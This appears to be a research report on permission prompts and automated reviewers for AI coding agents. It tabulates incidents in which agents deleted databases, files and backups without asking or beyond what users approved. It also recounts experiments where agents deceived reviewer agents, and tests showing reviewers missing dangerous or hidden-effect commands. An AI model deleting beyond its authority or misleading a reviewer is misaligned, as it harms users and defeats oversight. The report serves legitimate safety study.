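Three of the four failures fit this incident. The first is scope loss, specifically stale consent, because the effect of `terraform destroy` changed when the agent replaced the state file that listed the duplicates. The second is evidence loss, because the agent didn't mention the swap when it gave its reason. Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command. The third is persuasion, because the agent's reason was a sensible general rule that gave him no information about what the state file contained. He had earlier asked for a list before the agent deleted resources one by one, but he mentions no such list before the destroy command. There is no real sign of approval fatigue. It was about eleven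 at night, but he hadn't been answering prompts.

He didn't accept everything the agent wrote. Earlier, Claude had advised him to keep the new project separate from the old one, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rejecting that good advice and later accepting bad advice is what one would expect of a person who can't easily tell the difference.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and Rootly refers to "the command he approved". He can reasonably take the blame for running an agent without prompts on live infrastructure, but that doesn't mean he authorised deleting his course platform, which he had expressly told the agent not to touch.

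### Which incidents count against approval

| Case | What the user had a chance to approve | What happened | Who says so | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Nothing, despite instructions to ask | Live database deleted, later recovered | User's posts; the chief executive confirmed the deletion | Missing request |
| Claude Code home directory, December 2025 | Unclear | Most of a Mac's home directory deleted | User's post and log, as explained by Claude | Cannot be determined |
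| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | No approval of the deletion reported | Cloud service interrupted | Press report; Amazon blames access controls | Missing request |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Nothing, despite an instruction to confirm | Emails deleted | User's posts | Missing request |
| Claude Cowork photos, early 2026 | Deletion of "temporary Microsoft Office files" | 15 years of photos deleted, later restored | User's post and screenshot | Scope loss or missing request |
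| Terraform and the course platform, February 2026 | The command and a reason, in conversation | Live systems and backups deleted, later restored | User's blog post and interview | Scope loss, evidence loss, persuasion |
| PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026 | No approval reported | Live database and backups deleted | Founder's post | Missing request |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Unknown | Files reportedly deleted | A deleted Reddit post | Cannot be determined |
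| Codex's shortened prompt | The start of each command only | Hidden commands approved | User's forum post | Scope loss |
| Gemini CLI and "allow always" | A step in a software installation | Home directory contents deleted | User's GitHub issue | Scope loss |

The Codex and Gemini reports most clearly support the claim that a click may not be informed consent, because each user pressed yes and got something they hadn't knowingly allowed. The case of the user who approved Claude's deletions without reading also does. Grigorev's case supports the broader point that agreement can rest on a false picture of the action, but he saw no prompts, so it isn't evidence about them. Davidov's case supports the claim about clicks only if his "Allow" covered the later deletion.

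In the most famous incidents, Lemkin and Yue wanted to be asked, but their agents went ahead anyway. These cases therefore don't support the claim that approval may not be informed consent. If anything, they support approval prompts that the host program enforces. A request to delete a live database in the middle of a freeze would have been hard to misread, even with a poor description. In one of the 290 reports, a user asked GitHub's Copilot to move a file, and the agent proposed deleting the entire folder. A permission prompt appeared, and the folder was not deleted.

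## Approval requests designed to inform the user

Few researchers propose more prompts like the one in the Copilot report. Of the 21 proposals for agent permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only three have the user judge actions as they come up. But four of the five commercial agents they tried have the user do this at least some of the time.

Michael and Roesner describe three stages in handling a permission. First, the user expresses it, for example by picking "always", "once" or "never", writing a sentence such as "never email my files to strangers", or writing code. The system then turns this into an internal policy. A menu choice needs little translation, but a language model usually has to interpret a sentence, and some systems predict a policy from the task without asking the user. Finally, ordinary code, a language model or the user enforces the policy at run time. The user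 can lose control at any of these stages. For example, the system may turn her carefully written sentence into a rule she didn't mean, or a language model may apply a good rule inconsistently.

Twelve of the proposals aim to require little work from the user, 11 to give policies a precise formal meaning, and 12 to make enforcement independent of a language model's judgement. None fully achieves all three.

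The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user frequently or to let a language model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot combined the two approaches without telling the user. It created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require it to ask every time.

Michael and Roesner call this a forced trade-off. The description fits Claude Code less well, since a user can run auto mode and still write ask rules for the commands she wants to see. Their analysis relies on walkthroughs of closed products, without user tests, so it can't show whether any of the 21 proposals would improve people's decisions.

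### Descriptions the agent doesn't write

The model that proposes a command also describes it in the approval request, so a model that has been misled can give the user a false description. Trusted rendering avoids this by having a separate program write the request from the action itself.

Kodathala and colleagues built such a program, which they call a gateway, to run on another computer between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway makes a structured record of the kind of effect (such as read, delete, send or pay), the arguments, and every file, account or address the call targets. It writes the approval request from this record and displays it on the user's phone. If she approves, the phone signs a digital fingerprint of the record, and the gateway runs the call it has stored, regardless of what the agent sends next.

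In one example, an agent truthfully describes an email to the user's boss but leaves out a blind copy to another address, so the user sees nothing to object to. The gateway's approval request shows both addresses in the title and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted. The design therefore addresses both persuasion and scope loss caused by a bad description.

An accurate request is of little use if the action can change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building agents, but no proprietary coding agents. In four of the eight cases they could measure, someone could alter the action between approval and execution.

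The tests had no human participants. In 609 simulated attacks where the agent lied about its action, an approver programmed to compare the request with the task let through 54% when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway did. An approver programmed to believe the agent still let through 54% when the gateway wrote the description. Removing the agent's explanation cut that to 5%.

The researchers also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. They refused no harmless requests without the card and 16% with it, but most of these refusals cited dummy text that the researchers had used in place of real messages. Excluding those refusals, the figure would be about 2%. A language model reads every line of a card, but many people won't.

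Using a phone made no measurable difference because none of the experiments involved tampering with the display on the agent's own computer. A coding agent's host program could probably get much of the benefit by writing its existing prompts this way.

For shell commands, though, the gateway has the same limit as EffectGuard. A user who reads "Send this file to these two addresses" knows nearly everything about the action, but the accurate description of `./setup.sh` is "run this program", from which the developer learns almost nothing new.

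### Showing only the requests that matter

A host program can reduce fatigue by letting reversible, local actions run and asking only about actions that are hard to undo or affect things outside the project. Developers already seem to make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope and on whether it fitted the task. The paper recommends making consequential actions easier to review and telling users more clearly what they can reverse, but it did not test a design.

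Sorting requests has an obvious danger, which is that the user never sees a harmful request that the program has put in the wrong group. Let *s* be the share of dangerous requests that the program still shows, *c*₁ the share the user catches when she sees every request, and *c*₂ the share she catches when she sees only a few. Sorting catches more dangerous requests if

*s* × *c*₂ > *c*₁

Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session and 17% early on. If fewer prompts kept users at the early rate, they would catch more dangerous requests with sorting than without it as long as the program showed them at least 30% of the dangerous ones, which is an easy standard to meet. But even with perfect sorting, users would still approve 83% of the dangerous requests they saw.

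Users might do better than that, because sorting also makes dangerous requests a larger share of the ones they see. If one request in 100 is dangerous and the program shows the user ten that include it, one in ten of the requests the user sees is dangerous. Judging by Wauters's game, though, users would also refuse more harmless requests.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated the choice of when to ask, using approvers who became more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about payment amounts and new payees. In the last case, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking. Asking selectively made the approver more reliable, but the policy let through most of what the approver might have caught. The researchers note that the ranking changes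 with their assumptions about fatigue.

A sorter that evaluates each action separately will also miss harm that builds up over several actions. To address this, the gateway's standard policy requires a new approval after a user's agent has carried out five actions other than reading, or spent $200, within ten minutes. The next such action needs approval even if the user has allowed similar ones. For a coding agent, the five-action limit would probably bring back the constant prompts.

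### Approving a plan and checking the work

Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so it makes sense to ask for approval at the planning stage, where they already seem willing to give an opinion. In this design, the agent first writes a plan and the system works out which permissions the plan needs. The user reviews and edits those permissions, and the system checks every later action against the edited version.

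*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, supports most of these steps. It can infer permissions from a user's request or an execution plan, or translate a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule" into permissions. The user can change a permission before the system adds it. If the agent later tries to go beyond its permissions, the system denies access and displays the missing permission. This shows the user how far the request exceeds what she has already accepted, which an ordinary prompt does not.

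One drawback of *AC4A* is that the user must manage overlapping permissions. Two permissions can cover the same data, so removing one may not end the agent's access. Michael and Roesner consider *AC4A* one of the two proposals closest to achieving all three aims, but note that it relies on checking functions from outside tool makers, and that these functions could themselves use a language model.

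Checking an agent's actions against an approved plan can catch departures from the plan, but it doesn't catch a bad step within it. If the developer approves a plan that includes "run the setup script", `./setup.sh` will pass the check whatever it contains. The agent may not have opened the script when it wrote the plan, so the developer would be approving the step when the least is known about it.

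Checks during the work can make up for some of that. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to put them. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time, so a user who waits until the end will often have to find an early error and have the agent redo everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes up the user's time. The model uses the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to confirm, diagnose and redo work to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time, which are more frequent where steps are unreliable.

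In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Checkpoints reduced task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

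Zhou and colleagues compared their checkpoints with a single check at the end, so their results provide little evidence about developers who already get a prompt for nearly every command. Six of each participant's seven trials also contained an error, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. Participants also reviewed work the agent had already done. That works for a shopping cart, where the agent can replace a wrong item, but a checkpoint after a deletion comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions and reviewing plans before work starts, but they tested neither.

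### More choices than yes and no

A developer who is willing to let an agent search one folder may have to choose between approving each search and allowing all of them. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that offers choices in between. It works with tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to email, files and other services. If an agent asks to search a file, ConLeash might offer to allow searches of that file, its folder or the whole project. For an email, the user can limit the recipients and the files the agent may attach.

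ConLeash describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data are, and what kinds of effect it has. Call this description φ, and let φ′ be the boundary of an earlier approval. The call runs without a prompt if

φ ⊑ φ′

which means that it is no broader than the earlier approval in any of the four respects. A search of the same folder would pass, while a search of the home directory would produce a new prompt. A call that breaks one of the user's fixed rules does not run at all.

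ConLeash mainly addresses scope loss from approvals that persist. It also reduces fatigue because it doesn't ask again about calls inside the boundary. On a benchmark of 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls, it made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 calls. By their own definition, 291 of these calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 (95.5%). In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

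Claude Code's auto mode caught only six of the 291 crossings, but it looks for dangerous actions, not actions that exceed an earlier approval, and many of the crossings may have been harmless. Based on the same figures, ConLeash would interrupt the user at about one call in five if it prompted her for each crossing it detected.

It may also slow the agent because a language model classifies each call, which took 4.69 seconds on average. That would add about five minutes to a session of 65 calls, although the researchers expect to avoid most of the delay by preparing and storing classifications in advance.

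Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary interface with Allow, Deny and Always Allow buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. With ConLeash, 41.9% of calls ran under permissions the participants had already given. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and participants felt better informed and more confident about what they had allowed.

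The researchers consider the greater use of lasting permissions a security gain because each permission had a limit. That is plausible if the alternative is unlimited permission, but most decisions with the ordinary interface were not "Always Allow". A user who approves a folder when they would otherwise have approved one search has allowed more. The study shows that people liked and used bounded choices, but the paper reports no comparison of how many bad requests people refused with each interface, so it does not show that their choices were safer.

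Even a well-chosen boundary depends on what its user expects to happen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions a test of another system, Janus, in which a rule that suited one decision sometimes didn't fit a later case.

### Judging the action before seeing the agent's reasons

Another way to counter persuasion is to have the user think before she sees the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, before coding agents existed. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

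Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, which required them to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its answer immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the other designs, people followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. Without any AI, people got these same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs removed only part of the harm.

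Across all the questions, the two groups did about equally well. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

The host program could ask, "What do you expect this command to change?" in the permission prompt before showing anything the agent has written. Marta might have answered "the test database" and then noticed that the command named a shared server. Her answer would also record what she believed she was allowing, which a click does not. But asking this at every prompt would be too disruptive. A 30-second wait on each of 100 requests would take 50 minutes of a working day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs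 only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which again requires a way to identify those cases.

### Where the remedies conflict

Several of these designs have been tested with people, but very little of that testing involved permission requests. Zhou and colleagues tested the timing of checks, and Buçinca and colleagues tested decisions about food. *Options, Not Clicks* did study permissions, with 16 people. Hossain and colleagues' test of a consent ledger with 80 volunteers is the best evidence that a fuller request leads people to refuse more bad actions. Trusted rendering did very well, but it was tested only with programmed approvers and language models.

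The designs also conflict with each other. At the volunteers' median times, 100 requests would take about 28 minutes longer with the ledger than with a short description. Developers are unlikely to accept the extra time unless they see far fewer requests, and the usual way to show fewer is to let each approval cover more.

Simulations by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that broad approvals are safest for careful users, who need them least. Their gateway lets users tick a box to allow similar actions later. In a test where the agent tried to stretch such a permission to a new recipient, the box cut the attack success rate from 20% to zero with an approver that usually looked at the main details. With an approver that approved 30% of requests without looking, the box raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

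Clear summaries can also give users false confidence. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people who missed an error were more confident with the clearer interface. A line such as "Changes only the project folder" is easier to read than a shell command, but it gives the user less reason to check the command, even when the program that wrote the line is mistaken. Having a trusted component write the request stops the agent from misleading the user, but the component can still make mistakes.

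These conflicts are a reason to treat some requests differently from others. An agent can take routine actions in a sandbox without asking for approval, which leaves the user time to read a longer request when an action could do lasting damage. The conflicts are also a reason for requests to state plainly what nobody has checked.

### A better request for the setup script

The table shows a rewritten prompt for `./setup.sh`, assuming the script has 84 lines. The new prompt uses only facts that a host program could get without asking the agent.

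| Line in the new request | Where the host program gets it | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program that came with this project: `./setup.sh`, 84 lines | The tool call, the file and the project's history | Makes clear that someone else's code will run |
| You asked: "Get this project running on my machine" | The user's own message | Lets her compare the action with her instruction |
| The agent has read README.md, which also came with the project. It has not read `setup.sh` | The log of tool calls | Shows where the idea may have come from, and that the agent hasn't checked the script |
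| With full access, it can open any file you can, including saved access keys, and contact any server | The account and sandbox settings | States the blast radius |
| You can restore project files you have saved to its history. You can't take back anything the script sends | The project's history and general facts about networks | Separates damage she can undo from damage she can't |
| Not checked: what the script does and what it may download | A fixed warning | Keeps the summary from reading like an all-clear |
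| Open the script / Run it in the project folder with no network / Run it once with full access / Refuse this command / Refuse and don't try another way | The host program's available controls | Offers limits instead of a plain yes or no |

The two refusals follow a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which found that rejecting one action is a different decision from rejecting a whole approach. The request has no "don't ask again" option because the script could change before its next run. It also omits the agent's description. The study of user-authored policies similarly used prompts that described each action without recommending approval. A developer can still ask for the agent's reasons, preferably after reading the rest of the request.

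With the new request, the developer no longer has the false impression that the action is routine, but she still doesn't know what the script does or what it might download. The log shows that the agent read the README before proposing the command, but not whether the README caused the proposal. The line about the README would be the same for an ordinary project and a malicious one, so she can't use it to judge whether the README's author is honest.

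The restricted run is the most useful addition, because she can understand its limits without understanding the script. But many setup scripts download libraries, so this one may well fail without the network. She would then face a second request while her project was half installed, and granting full access would be the easiest way to finish. The host program could instead offer access only to the servers the script had tried to reach, but she would have to judge whether to trust them.

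Nobody has tested this request. Its longest lines would be the same for every unfamiliar script, so after a few weeks she might skip "Not checked" as easily as she now skips the command. To find out, researchers would have to follow developers until the new request is familiar, and include some scripts the developers ought to refuse.

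## Rules set in advance and automated reviewers in place of the click

Even a well-designed approval request interrupts the user's other work and comes after the agent has chosen a command. She could instead decide beforehand, by writing rules about what the agent may do or by letting an automated reviewer answer for her. Either would spare her most of the prompts, but she would be making one broad decision instead of many small ones, at a time when she knows less about the actions it will cover.

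### Rules that ask again

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether rules people write themselves protect them from overreach, meaning agent actions outside the task or authority the user gave. The 113 participants lived in the US and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and follow-up work.

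The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven overreached: calling the airport to confirm the flight, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

One group of participants answered a prompt for every action. A second group answered only the prompts that a language model passed on. A third group first set four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each rule, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

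| | Approve every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group.

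The rules had little effect because few of them decided in advance whether an action would run. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group produced a prompt. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically.

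In one category, reading private data, every attempt was overreach, so a rule of "Never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose to be asked. They couldn't have known beforehand that every attempt would be overreach, and being asked must have seemed the cautious choice. But people who put off refusing may not refuse later. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "Never" to a similar example were later asked whether to approve the action, and they approved it in 24.

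The study supports per-action approval in that the people who answered every prompt blocked the most overreach. But they still let through four in ten of these actions, and the rules failed mostly when someone approved a prompt, which weakens the case for relying on approval. Model review had the same problem, because the model passed all seven overreach actions to the user, and those that went ahead had human approval too.

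Those participants saw fewer prompts, most of them for overreach, yet they blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18. This is some evidence that showing people only the suspicious requests doesn't make them more careful. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, so participants probably had little fatigue to relieve.

It isn't clear why the rules group approved so much. People who chose "Never" got no prompts in that category, so those who did get prompts may have been more permissive. But that can't fully explain the purchases. Thirty-one of the 35 were asked about travel insurance, and 19 bought it. Counting the other four as refusals gives a rate of 54%, compared with 35% among people who approved every action. People who chose "Ask me first" may have felt that their rule was already protecting them, but the study didn't test this.

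People can give informed consent to overreach. A participant who read "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and said yes understood the purchase and gave the assistant new authority. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call to the airport, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the overreach prompts and the rules group approved 61%. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the task, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. The study shows that people approve things they didn't ask for, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood what they approved.

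Rules about consequences also depend on software recognising those consequences. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions. A simulated "Never" rule based on that sorting failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The main experiment used fixed categories, so rules in a real product could do worse than the participants' rules did.

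### What an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer decides whether to allow each action as it comes up, in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The second stage cuts the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

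The reviewer has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Its default settings include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletions of cloud storage and changes that disable logging. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" has not given permission. By August 2026, Anthropic had also designed the reviewer to refuse some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user approves them. The user would then have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

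A refusal normally goes back to the agent with a reason. The agent then tries a safer method or asks the user. The host program itself asks the user only after repeated refusals, and it ends the session if nobody is there to answer.

Codex handles refusals in much the same way. OpenAI instructs the agent to find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

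In OpenAI's own tests, Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic requests in which the agent was overeager and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second result is promising for convenience, but it isn't evidence of good judgement if users approve without reading. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

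### Comparisons by the companies that sell the agents

Anthropic bases its case for making auto mode the default partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and partly on real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Actions at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

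These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes the two modes hard to compare. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 60 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems caught every harmful session but flagged 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,500 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.0% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

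Auto mode was also optional at the time, so people who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of them probably had broad allow rules, so harmful commands may have run without a prompt. The result is consistent with the tester experiment, but it can't show that switching modes would more than halve the harm.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer too. In the same announcement, it promotes auto mode for long unattended work and reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more sets of code changes. It still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier account of the design, it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

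Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so there was almost nothing for auto mode's reviewer to stop. Codex's reviewer may have contributed more, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded without it. The comparison may not be reliable, because OpenAI has since updated its reviewer and the attackers had developed their attacks against a different Claude model.

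### Independent tests of automated reviewers

Outside researchers have found much higher failure rates when the danger or the user's permission is hard to judge. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for tasks such as cleaning up old project branches and cancelling jobs. The requests made the user's goal clear but left out something important, such as exactly which items to delete. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

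The 81.0% is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous and ordinary ones usually aren't. It is also an end-to-end rate, so it can include edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. But people do write vague requests. When a request doesn't make clear what it covers, the reviewer lacks information it needs, as does a user asked to approve a command whose effects are unclear.

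A reviewer can also fail because a command's effects may not be visible in its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless program, so a reviewer judging by the command alone could not tell the two apart.

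The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode with a different reviewer model, so their results don't describe the product as sold. With this reviewer, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when an agent worked without any approval. On another benchmark of 682 tasks, where the danger was more often visible, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. These differences are only approximate because the runs with and without approval seem to have used different host programs.

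Caper, an automated reviewer, runs each command in a container with no network and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which servers it tried to reach. A language model then compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

When Caper replaced the usual reviewer in Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewer models, harm in the hidden-danger tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A stricter reviewer would not have achieved the same result. Without the report, Caper's own reviewer stopped more harm than most rivals but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% for the standalone version with the report.

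For `./setup.sh`, this would improve on both a human click and the current reviewers, since Caper would observe the script as it runs. But Caper can't roll back the effects of a live network request. An attacker could also write a script that does nothing harmful until it leaves the container. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test this case.

The test left out Codex's reviewer, which judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, because most of the harm in the tasks happened inside it. This limit also affects users who rely on the reviewer, since an agent may delete their project files without the deletion ever being reviewed.

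| Test | What the reviewer faced | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| OpenAI, Codex's reviewer | Synthetic overeager requests | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | Actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, auto mode with another reviewer model | Harm hidden inside a program | Harm in 62.7% of tasks |

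An automated reviewer can also easily achieve a low miss rate by refusing too much. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) therefore recommends testing every change to a reviewer against a fixed set of legitimate requests, such as routine refunds. One reviewer in the study blocked every forbidden effect but rejected legitimate requests each time the researchers repeated the test.

### Reviewers that another agent can talk round

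Replacing the person with an automated reviewer doesn't remove persuasion if the reviewer reads the agent's case for approval. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one AI agent seek approval from another for something the second had good reason to reject. The request was for a business feature that broke data protection rules (such as scoring employees from their workplace messages), a software release with a security flaw, or a scientific report that had quietly departed from its published analysis plan.

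The reviewing agent had the relevant rules and could inspect the submission. In the comparison runs, the requesting agent presented its case neutrally and accepted the decision. In the others, it had instructions to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion in a conversation of up to eight turns. Across the three settings, instructions to persuade raised the approval rate by 18.9 percentage points, instructions to deceive by 31.2, and instructions to coerce by only 5.7.

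Part of the increase may have come from asking again, because an agent trying to influence the reviewer could continue after a refusal, whereas the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision. Although the agents were told not to make things up, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, and these runs produced 62% of the approvals.

Reviewers were good at recognising threats, and named the coercion in 80% of the rejections that followed one. They were worse at questioning plausible claims. In the software reviews, an agent might assert something it couldn't have known about how the company ran its systems, and the reviewer would repeat it as true. A developer who accepts "nothing uses this table" makes much the same mistake.

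This supports Anthropic's choice to withhold the agent's prose from its reviewer. But the experiment doesn't show how often coding agents would try such tactics, because the researchers told the agents to use them. It also involved conversations between agents, while auto mode's reviewer receives a command and the user's messages. Withholding the agent's arguments may also deprive the reviewer of a fact that would justify an unusual but sensible action.

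### Consent to a policy or a reviewer

A user who accepts a rule or a reviewer might still have consented to the later actions as a class, even if she never sees them. Medicine has two comparable practices. With blanket consent, a person agrees to a range of future uses or procedures, such as the use of a tissue sample in studies that nobody has designed yet. With an advance directive, a patient records which treatments she would accept or refuse if she became unable to decide, or names someone to decide for her.

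A permission rule resembles the list of treatments in a patient's advance directive, and an automated reviewer resembles the person she names to decide for her. But people usually name someone who knows them well, whereas the reviewer has only the user's messages and the project's instructions to go on. Directives also exist because a patient may be unable to choose later. A developer usually can choose but would rather not, so a vague authorisation can't be excused as necessary.

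Written directives have the same weakness as the rules in Yan's study. An instruction such as "no aggressive treatment" may not fit a case its writer never imagined, and writing a more detailed one takes more foresight. A firm refusal is easier to apply, because someone who never wants an agent to read her private messages can say so without predicting why it might try.

Accepting a rule or a reviewer can be informed consent, since a person can authorise someone to act within general guidelines. She then has to understand the arrangement rather than each command, including which actions it covers, what information the reviewer lacks and roughly how it fails. In auto mode, she also has to know that the reviewer judges a script without observing it run.

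The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that auto mode overrides the permission mode a user has set for a subagent, so a restriction the user thinks is in force may not apply.

A user who knows that an automated reviewer makes mistakes accepts a risk by relying on it, but she doesn't authorise whatever goes wrong, just as approving a script that could do anything doesn't authorise everything it does. If the reviewer lets an agent delete a database the task never involved, she still hasn't allowed the deletion.

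The user's own words matter more when an automated reviewer replaces the click, because the reviewer checks them for permission. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every tool call the researchers presented when the instruction for the call came from the user's own input. A typed instruction is usually better evidence of consent than a keypress, since the user chose the words. But she may have pasted text she hadn't read, or written "clean this up" with only a few files in mind.

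When auto mode is the default, users' consent to it is doubtful. Anthropic announced in August that users who hadn't chosen a setting would receive a notice, and that their new sessions would then start in auto mode. Someone who reads the notice and carries on may have agreed to auto mode, but someone who dismisses the notice hasn't authorised anything, much as a patient who doesn't object hasn't necessarily consented. A company administrator can also choose auto mode for everyone, which may be a valid decision about the company's own systems but doesn't mean that each employee has consented.

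The user must also be able to withdraw consent. In a terminal, she can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab, unless an administrator has fixed the setting. Withdrawal affects only later actions, so a broad authorisation is easier to defend when the agent's work is reversible, and hardest to defend for leaks and permanent deletions.

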